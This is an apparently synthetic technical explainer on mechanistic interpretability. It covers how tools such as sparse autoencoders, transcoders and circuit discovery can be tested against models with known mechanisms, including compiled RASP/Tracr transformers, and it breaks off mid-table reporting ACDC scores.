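# Interpretable-by-design models as ground-truth tests for interpretability tools

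## What interpretability tools claim, and why they are hard to check

A neural network learns its behaviour from data. Its designers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and an optimiser then sets millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method from the weights and the intermediate values the network computes. Most of its methods are post-hoc tools, which researchers apply to an already trained model to get a description of part of its computation. No one knows the correct description for an ordinary model, so researchers have nothing to compare the tool's output with. One response is to test the tools on models that people have built or trained so that they do know how the models work.

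### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, once through attention and once through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step known as normalisation:

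$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Attention consists of several heads, which move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions (its attention pattern) and adds a transformed mixture of the vectors at those positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation.

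Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. This makes it meaningful to ask how much one part contributed.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents. They usually take each feature to be a direction in the space of activations. A layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two features, each independently equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second,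 unless both occur together, when $h$ is zero and both look absent. If each feature occurs in one input in a hundred, both occur together in one in ten thousand, and these readings account for about 99% of each feature's variance, while a purely linear reading accounts for at most half.

Superposition lets features share neurons as long as few of the features are present at once, but then no neuron stands for just one feature. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can arise without it.

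A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. A standard example is in a two-layer transformer that is given the sequence A B C A B and should predict C. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position holding C also records that the previous token was B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that follows the first B and copies its token, C, to the output. The parts of this circuit are attention heads, but other circuits are made up of neurons, whole MLPs or features.

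### What the tools produce

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses superposition directly. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few learned vectors. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

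The vector $z$ is several times longer than $h$, but training pushes most of its entries to zero by minimising $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature direction. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. This produces a dictionary of thousands or even millions of labelled directions, which researchers would like to claim are the units in which the model represents its input. One reason to doubt this is that the dictionary depends on the random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same between training runs.

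SAEs describe a state of the network. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduces transcoders meant to describe a step of computation. They have the same form as SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. If feature $i$ in an earlier transcoder has decoder vector $d_i$ and feature $j$ in a later one has encoder vector $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the input. The dot product is fixed after training, so it seems to describe how the model connects the two features in general, but it does so only to the extent that the transcoder computes the way the MLP does.

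Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$. When the researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with its reconstruction, the resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded easy ones. This match is not close enough to explain a particular answer. For a single prompt, they therefore fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the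 original run and add an error term wherever the CLT's reconstruction differs from the original MLP output, so the model's outputs match the original's exactly by construction.

The researchers draw an attribution graph from this patched-up copy. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge from $s$ to $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of the source times the strength of the linear connection, and the weights of the edges arriving at a feature add up to its input before thresholding. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The finished graph looks like a causal account of how the model reached its answer, but it has one large gap. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not show why a head attended where it did. On a prompt that repeats "Aunt"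 and expects "Sally", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model shows an influence from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but leaves out the matching of "Aunt" with "Aunt" that allowed the model to copy "Sally".

Circuit discovery stays inside the original model. The researcher picks a behaviour, defined by a set of prompts and a metric $M$ such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and then disturbs parts of the model to see which ones matter:

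- Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the value from a run on an altered prompt. In either case the importance of the part is the drop in $M$.
- ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automates patching. It works backwards from the output, tests one connection at a time, and discards every connection whose replacement changes the metric by less than a threshold.
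- Attribution patching avoids the separate run for each connection. It estimates the effect as $\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e}\cdot(h_e^{\text{clean}}-h_e^{\text{corrupt}})$, which needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all connections together. The price is a first-order approximation that can go wrong where the model is strongly nonlinear.
- Learned masks turn the search into an optimisation problem. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give every node an on/off switch, hold switched-off nodes at their average activation, and train the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of remaining nodes low.

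The output is a list of nodes or edges that is usually claimed to be both sufficient (ablating everything else preserves the behaviour) and necessary (ablating the listed parts degrades it).

### Two mechanisms with the same answers

The XOR function takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two neurons can compute it by counting. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$, the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and the output is the first minus twice the second. Two neurons can also compute it by taking differences. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and the output is their sum.

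| $a, b$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | Counting output | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | Difference output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a model's MLP works by counting, but a transcoder with two features, trained on the four ordinary inputs, learns the difference mechanism instead. Its reconstruction error is zero, and its features have clear labels, "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$". Ablation also supports these labels, since subtracting the "$a$ without $b$" feature from the MLP's output on (1, 0) changes the answer from 1 to 0. Yet neither of the model's neurons computes either feature. The training objective even favours the wrong mechanism, because the difference features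 have a total activation of 2 over the four inputs, against 5 for the model's actual neurons, and so incur a lower sparsity penalty. The mismatch shows up only on an input outside the test data, such as (2, 0), where the model outputs 0 and the transcoder predicts 2.

Circuit discovery can fail on the same neurons. Suppose one network contains all four, adds the two pairs' outputs, and answers "yes" when the total exceeds 0.75. All four answers stay correct when either pair is deleted, whether by setting it to zero or by fixing it at its average. A search for a small sufficient circuit can therefore return either the counting pair or the difference pair. Both have two neurons, the same number of connections, and perfect accuracy. Testing for necessity does not decide between them, because the network still works when either pair is deleted, so both fail the test.

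This can happen without a contrived network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons, on the same function (XOR) and enumerated every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and, on average, about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. When they repeated this across network sizes, every network had more than one valid reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, so a large model that does many things with the same parts may have fewer rival explanations. How many fewer is unknown, because nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large model.

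Some of these differences between explanations are harmless, because people can describe one mechanism in more or less detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that under a formal definition of "interpretation" a circuit will always have more than one, depending on the level of abstraction. But Méloux and colleagues held the level of description fixed and still found explanations that contradict one another. They also raise the practical reply that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. That seems right for steering a model on familiar inputs. It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what a model will do in untested situations, where two explanations that agree on all the available data can make different predictions, as they do in the last row of the table.

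Careful researchers have run into this problem on real networks. Barez and colleagues describe three teams that studied the algorithm small networks learn for group operations, a family of tasks from abstract algebra. The first team explained the algorithm, the second judged that explanation incomplete and proposed a different one, and the third found both incomplete.

### What the usual measures miss

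In all of these cases, the question is how faithful the explanation is, meaning how accurately it describes the computation the model actually performs, beyond matching its outputs. Researchers can rarely measure faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies.

Reconstruction error, the standard score for SAEs and transcoders, weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, which can be very different from how much the model depends on it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs, anywhere after the first token, barely changed the model's output. A common refinement inserts the reconstruction into the model and measures how much worse its predictions get. This comes closer to measuring what the model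 depends on, but it still tests only outputs, and the difference mechanism above would get a perfect score.

A small circuit is easier to read, but its size is not evidence that it is the right one. Gao and colleagues, who use the number of edges as their main measure, call this only a proxy for interpretability. In the XOR experiments, preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

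Readable labels are the most persuasive evidence to people and perhaps the least reliable. Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues also review, trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder frozen at random values, or with decoder directions that could move only slightly from their starting values. They then measured how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its label. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. This result is somewhat less damning than it seems, because the other parts of the restricted SAEs still learned from data, and a harder test, which required editing a few features to control a specific behaviour, did distinguish a frozen decoder from trained ones. Even so, a good labelling score is weak evidence that training found the model's own directions.

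Perturbation experiments go further than any of these. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their patched-up copy can match every output on a prompt while using a different mechanism, so they make the same small changes to features in the copy and the original and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the discrepancies grow over the following layers. No threshold establishes what score is good enough, and 0.8 could reflect a correct mechanism with some noise or a wrong mechanism that responds similarly to small changes. Ameisen and colleagues also give an example of how a CLT could mislead. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, single-layer transcoders show features for the city and the country activating each other back and forth through the layers, while the CLT collapses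 this exchange into features at the first layer. If the original model works by such an exchange, the CLT's simpler graph is wrong.

A testbed, a model whose mechanism researchers know well enough to score a tool against, can supply the missing standard. They run the tool as they would on any other network and compare its output with a reference answer, the features or circuit that they take the testbed to use. Dense models, the ordinary kind in which almost all weights are nonzero, come with no such answer. Several kinds of model do, with varying degrees of certainty:

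- Compiled models are transformers whose weights a compiler writes from a human-readable program.
- Semi-synthetic models learn by gradient descent, but their training forces them to follow a circuit that researchers chose in advance.
- Weight-sparse models, such as the ones Gao and colleagues trained on Python code, have most of their weights fixed at exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with few enough connections for a person to trace.
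- Activation-sparse models allow only a few neurons per layer to be active at once, in the hope that each neuron will then stand for one thing.
- Bilinear models have MLP layers that multiply two linear maps of the input and use no other nonlinearity, so researchers can work out from the weights alone how those layers combine their inputs.

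## What it means to know a model's mechanism

In one sense, researchers already know the mechanism of any network whose weights they have, because they can compute each activation on any input, change it, and run the rest of the network to see the effect. A testbed has to provide more than these calculations.

As Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) recount in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor and failed to recover its high-level organisation, even though they could observe every part and engineers had designed it in neat modules. Neural networks pose a further difficulty because many sets of weights describe the same computation. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that reordering a layer's neurons, or scaling a neuron's input weights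 up and its output weights down to match, doesn't change what the layer does.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) writes out in full a small network that shows what knowing the meaning would add to knowing the arithmetic. The network receives two pairs of binary inputs and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. The arithmetic of its first four neurons is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$. The meaning is the further claim that the first two neurons together hold the variable "first pair same", because they are equal exactly when the first pair matches, and that the other two do this for the second pair. Someone who knows this can predict that setting the first two neurons to 1 and 0 will make the network answer as if the first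 pair differed, whatever the first pair really is.

A reference answer is a claim about a model's mechanism. It names some variables, the parts of the network that hold them, and (often only implicitly) the parts that do not matter. A testbed provides the model's weights and also a reason, independent of the tool under test, to believe such a claim.

### Where the reference answer comes from

The strongest reason to believe a claim about a model's mechanism is that someone wrote the weights to fit it. This can be done by hand for a tiny network. For larger ones, Tracr compiles programs in a small language called RASP into working transformers. The programmer knows which head or MLP carries out each step before running the model, and this knowledge can serve as a reference answer that is correct unless the compiler has a bug. However, the compiled models are less realistic than trained ones.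 Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in Tracr's models are zero and that none of their features are in superposition.

Gupta and colleagues instead choose a circuit and train a model by gradient descent to implement it, so the chosen circuit serves as the reference answer. They mainly use interchange interventions, which replace the value of one part of the model with the value it takes on a second input. Training penalises any difference between the resulting output and what the chosen circuit would produce after the same swap.

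This alone doesn't rule out other nodes affecting the output, as Gupta and colleagues show with a network that should compute $3x+2$ using one of its three nodes. Suppose the intended node carries $3x+2$ while the other two carry $x$ and $-x$. The output is right, and swapping the intended node changes it exactly as it should, because the other two cancel. But swapping either of the other two alone also changes the output, so the circuit leaves out part of what the network does. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for any change in the output when they swap a node outside the circuit. They train their main models until both tests reach 100% on held-out data. This is strong evidence, though it covers only inputs from the task, and a node outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output.

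Researchers who build weight-sparse, activation-sparse and bilinear models constrain the architecture so that whatever training produces will be simple enough to read. They find the reference answer after training instead of choosing a circuit in advance. *Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), describes a small activation-sparse language model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, and a gate sets all but the eight most active to zero. Korznikov and colleagues say that this gives structural ground truth, because the MLP's output is by design a sum of at most eight known vectors. They say it also gives semantic ground truth, meaning that each neuron stands for something a person can recognise. The design doesn't guarantee this, so they checked it by having a language model describe 100 sampled neurons and use the descriptions to predict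 where each neuron fires. Its accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The semantic sense deserves much less trust than the other, because it rests on a labelling score, and scores of this kind barely separated fully trained SAEs from ones with frozen parts. Weight-sparse models have a related problem. The circuits that Gao and colleagues report come from a learned mask, which is itself a circuit-discovery tool, and there are doubts about whether those circuits are right. A mechanism that researchers identify after training can still be useful, but someone has to test it before using it to test interpretability tools.

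### Scoring a circuit

Scoring a tool against a reference circuit is mostly counting. For example, if a testbed has 1,000 possible edges (connections between parts) and 9 belong to the true circuit, a tool that returns 12 edges, 8 of them correct, has missed 1 true edge and included 4 wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of returned edges that are right) | 8 / 12 | 0.67 |
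| Recall (share of true edges that the tool found) | 8 / 9 | 0.89 |
| False positive rate (share of wrong edges that the tool returned) | 4 / 991 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy (share of all edges sorted correctly) | 995 / 1,000 | 0.995 |

Accuracy is useless here because a tool that returned no edges would score 0.991, but precision and recall are informative. Twelve edges picked at random would include about 0.1 true ones on average, so finding eight by chance is very unlikely.

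Many tools give each edge an importance score rather than returning a fixed list, and the researcher chooses the threshold for keeping an edge. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so the evaluation doesn't depend on a single choice. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

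When true edges are rare, this area can make a tool look much better than it is. Suppose a tool ranks 50 wrong edges first, then all 9 true ones, then the other 941 wrong ones. Each true edge ranks above 941 of the 991 wrong ones, so the area is 0.95. Yet a user who looked at the top 50 edges would see none of the real circuit, and one who included enough edges to get all 9 true ones would have a precision of 9/59, or 0.15. For anyone who plans to read the circuit, precision at a realistic circuit size matters more than the area under the curve.

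The result also depends on what counts as an edge the tool returned. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compare two ways of running a discovered circuit. The strict one keeps only the selected edges. The looser one, which most circuit studies use, keeps every outgoing edge of any part with at least one selected edge. The looser rule raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points. They measured performance on the task, with no reference answer, but the choice matters just as much when there is one. If nine selected edges start from nine different parts with 20 outgoing edges each, the looser rule keeps 180 edges.

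### Scoring features

Learned features almost never match the true ones exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. The usual score is the mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true vector $u_i$, it takes the most similar learned vector $r_j$, and then it averages over the $N$ true vectors:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a tool learns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first true vector has an exact match, so its highest cosine similarity is 1. The second has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with (0.6, 0.8) and 0 with (1, 0), so its highest is 0.8. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average of these two values, 0.9.

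A dictionary can beat the tool's score of 0.9 without having learned anything. Eight vectors spaced evenly around a circle are 45 degrees apart, so every direction in the plane lies within 22.5 degrees of one of them. The cosine of 22.5 degrees is 0.92, so these vectors would score at least that whatever the true features were. Taking a maximum over a large dictionary always raises the score in this way, and the score means little until one subtracts what a dictionary that had learned nothing would get.

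The effect is weaker in high dimensions but still large enough to matter. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder, each with 8,192 features, on one layer of their model, where the vectors have 256 dimensions. On the vectors that the neurons write to the output, the transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE's decoder 0.465, which they report as a 52.6% advantage. But 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would be expected to score about 0.24. If that score is counted as zero and a perfect score as 100%, the transcoder gets about 62% and the SAE about 30%, so the transcoder's score is roughly twice the SAE's. The baseline should probably be higher than 0.24, because real feature vectors tend to cluster in some directions, and a dictionary that had learned only where they cluster would beat a uniformly random one. A better baseline would draw random vectors with the same overall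 spread as the data, or train the same tool on a model with shuffled weights.

MMCS also misses other errors. It averages over true vectors only, so a thousand meaningless extra features don't lower the score. Comparing each learned vector with its nearest true one would expose them. Two true vectors can also match the same learned vector. In the example above, a dictionary containing only the blend (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.71, even though it doesn't separate the two features. And a vector can point in the right direction while its feature activates on the wrong inputs, so Korznikov and colleagues also compare the transcoder's input vectors with those of the true neurons.

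### When several answers fit

All of these scores assume one right answer. The earlier XOR network had two, a counting pair and a difference pair. If the reference answer lists the counting pair and a tool returns the difference pair, precision and recall are both zero, even though the tool has found a circuit that performs the task perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues found the 85 perfect circuits in their XOR network by searching for circuits first and then interpreting them. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its variables. They measured the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps of internal values after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm does after the corresponding swap. They tried only two algorithms by hand and found 159 ways to place them in the network with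 perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

When the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training on several functions at once had reduced the number of explanations, but many can remain even when the task is richer. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

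Those searches assigned variables to particular neurons. Since a variable may lie along a direction that no single neuron represents, researchers often apply an alignment map first, an invertible function that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap one of the new coordinates and translate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm fits every network that meets five conditions:

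- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if a layer retains everything about the input, a flexible enough map can compute any variable from it. Since every possible output has an activation that produces it, the map can also turn any swapped value into an activation that gives the desired answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

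Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They trained flexible maps on the Pythia family of language models, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps were less prone to this, and on the largest model tested they approached a perfect score only after the model had been trained.

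Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. They argue that the network does implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each map gives real control over its behaviour, but that most of the algorithms don't explain that behaviour. In their example, a circuit computes whether the first pair of inputs matches, separately computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and outputs that answer. An invertible relabelling turns it into a circuit that judges whether each pair matches and compares the two judgements. Many people would deny that the original circuit compares anything. Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to generalisation. A system that really compares judgements could take a new kind of object, judge whether a pair is the same or different, and reuse everything else, but a convoluted relabelling gives no reason to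 expect that.

The original experiments give some support for this, since the flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training set. Generalisation is a sensible extra requirement and would rule out many artificial matches. However, it leaves open how far from the training data a researcher has to test, and requiring linear maps does not settle the matter either.

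Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show why with a thought experiment. A language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly is given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. Each activation has two coordinates, one for gender and one for grammatical number, with "man" at (−1, −0.5) and "woman" at (1, −0.5). A negative second coordinate means singular. If the map picks out the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes, replacing the "man" activation's component along the diagonal with the one from "woman" moves the activation to (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model outputs "are". A researcher who saw only the intervention would conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

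The same thing can happen without an artificial neuron if one direction separates the inputs and an unrelated one steers the output. Sutter and Yao's team found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Matching an algorithm under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. In a testbed, the error is easy to catch because the gender neuron visibly connects to nothing.

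Better tests can help too. Méloux, Pimentel and their co-authors built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, made deliberately broken versions, and tried more than thirty measures of validity on them. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated good explanations from bad ones, and only when they also disturbed the parts that the explanation left out. The $3x+2$ example shows the same thing. A measure they designed on this principle passed every test, in some cases with as few as 30 sampled interventions. However, they supplied the correct mapping from parts to variables by hand, and nobody has that mapping for a dense model.

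It is less clear how much non-uniqueness matters in real language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges but worked on each other's prompts, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the method told them apart. They conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits for a single mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its own set of circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in trained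 models. It found rival circuits often when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and more rarely when it was high.

A low edge score can mean that a tool is wrong or that it found another valid circuit. A fair test would either accept every valid circuit or use a model that has only one. Compiled models come closest to having only one, because the parts their programs do not use are mostly zero. The penalty that Gupta and colleagues apply also pushes their models toward a single valid circuit. There is no similar reason to expect only one in sparse or bilinear models, so their users would have to look for other valid circuits before treating a mismatch as an error.

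### From the testbed to the dense model

Suppose a tool does recover the reference answer on a testbed. Concluding that its output on a dense model deserves trust takes three premises:

1. The reference answer is right.
2. The score measures what the tool's users claim for it.
3. The testbed resembles the dense model in the respects that matter to the tool.

Testbeds are hard to design largely because the need for a known mechanism conflicts with the need to resemble ordinary models. A compiled model's mechanism is known with near certainty, but the model is unlike anything that training produces. A sparse model trained on ordinary text looks more like a dense one, but researchers have to work out its mechanism, partly with the kinds of methods they hoped to test. Training a model to implement a chosen circuit is a compromise between these two approaches.

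The SAE's score of 0.465 on the sparse transformer is evidence against the claim that SAEs recover the vectors a model computes with, but much weaker evidence against using an SAE only to describe what a layer's activations contain. Olah makes this distinction when he argues that many flaws are forgivable in a tool that models representation, whereas a tool that models computation has to get the mechanism right. He also separates faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder that breaks one mechanism into many small features is harder to read but may still be accurate, while one that invents a mechanism is wrong. MMCS can be low in either case, so a low score doesn't show which has occurred.

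Whether a test model resembles real models closely enough also depends on the tool being tested. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their comparison because their models each perform a single task and so have too few features to show superposition. The same models may still be good for testing circuit discovery, which does not rely on superposition in the same way.

Drawing conclusions from a tool's failure on a testbed requires a weaker version of the third premise. If a tool cannot find a nine-edge circuit in a small model without superposition, its users need to explain why it should do better on a large model with a lot of superposition. They may be able to. For example, a method that estimates importance from gradients could fail on the unusual weights a compiler produces but work well on trained ones. To support that explanation, they would need to show that the method succeeds on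 a trained model whose circuit is already known.

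## Models compiled from programs

Compiling a program into a transformer requires a language in which every program describes something a transformer can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed one, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021).

### Writing a transformer as a program

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. The built-in variable `tokens` is the input itself, and the built-in variable `indices` lists the positions, starting from 0. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does, so `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3 on a three-token input.

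Two instructions, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions, producing a square grid of answers. For each position, `aggregate` then averages a variable over the positions marked "yes" in that position's row. To reverse a list, for example, a program selects for each position the one equally far from the other end, then aggregates `tokens`. Each row has a single "yes", so the average is the token at the selected position.

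RASP is deliberately limited to match the transformer architecture. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A selection test can compare only two positions at a time, because attention also compares positions in pairs. These limits let Weiss and colleagues determine from a program how many layers and heads are enough to run it.

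A three-line program computes the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The same calculation is useful for checking brackets, which balance if the fraction of opening brackets never falls below the fraction of closing ones and the two are equal at the end. On the input x, a, c, x, the program gives:

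| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that `prevs` selects | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### From program to weights

A RASP program determines the rough shape of a transformer but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that fills them in. It works in six steps:

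1. Tracr traces the program and turns it into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, each operation is a node, and the output is the end point.
2. It lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. With at most three tokens, for instance, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each node separately. A `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which works as a lookup table for categories and approximates functions of numbers with straight-line segments.
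4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that subspace for the variable throughout the network.
6. It merges blocks that share a layer and writes out the weight matrices.

The fraction program compiles to a two-layer model with one head per layer and a residual stream of 14 dimensions, each with a known meaning. Twelve dimensions hold the input. They include one-hot encodings of the token and its position (one dimension per possible value, set to 1 for the actual value and 0 for the rest) and a dimension that is always 1. The other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

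The first layer's head does nothing, because Tracr's models always start with attention and this program doesn't need it there. The first layer's MLP then reads the token dimensions and writes 1 or 0 into `is_x`. The second layer's head uses the position dimensions to select where to attend, averages `is_x` over those positions, and writes the result into `frac_prevs`. The last MLP does nothing.

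The head has to turn a yes-or-no selection into attention weights. It gives a score of 1 to every position up to and including the current one, and 0 to later positions. Tracr also puts a special token at the start of every input, gives it a score of 1/2, and multiplies all the scores by 100. If $n$ positions pass the test and $m$ fail it, each passing position gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{100}}{n\,e^{100}+e^{50}+m}\approx\frac{1}{n}$$

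The starting token gets almost no weight here. It is a fallback for programs in which some position selects nothing, since attention weights must add up to 1. At the token "c", the head selects three positions, whose `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, and writes their average, 1/3.

### Testing circuit discovery

ACDC, the algorithm that deletes connections one at a time, had an early test on compiled models. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran it on the fraction program, whose reference circuit has 10 edges, and on a three-layer model that reverses a list, whose circuit has 15. They compared it with two pruning methods that they adapted for the purpose. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask by gradient descent, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) estimates importance from gradients, much as attribution patching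 does. The scores are areas under the ROC curve for edges:

| Method | Fraction, patching | Fraction, zero ablation | Reversal, patching | Reversal, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

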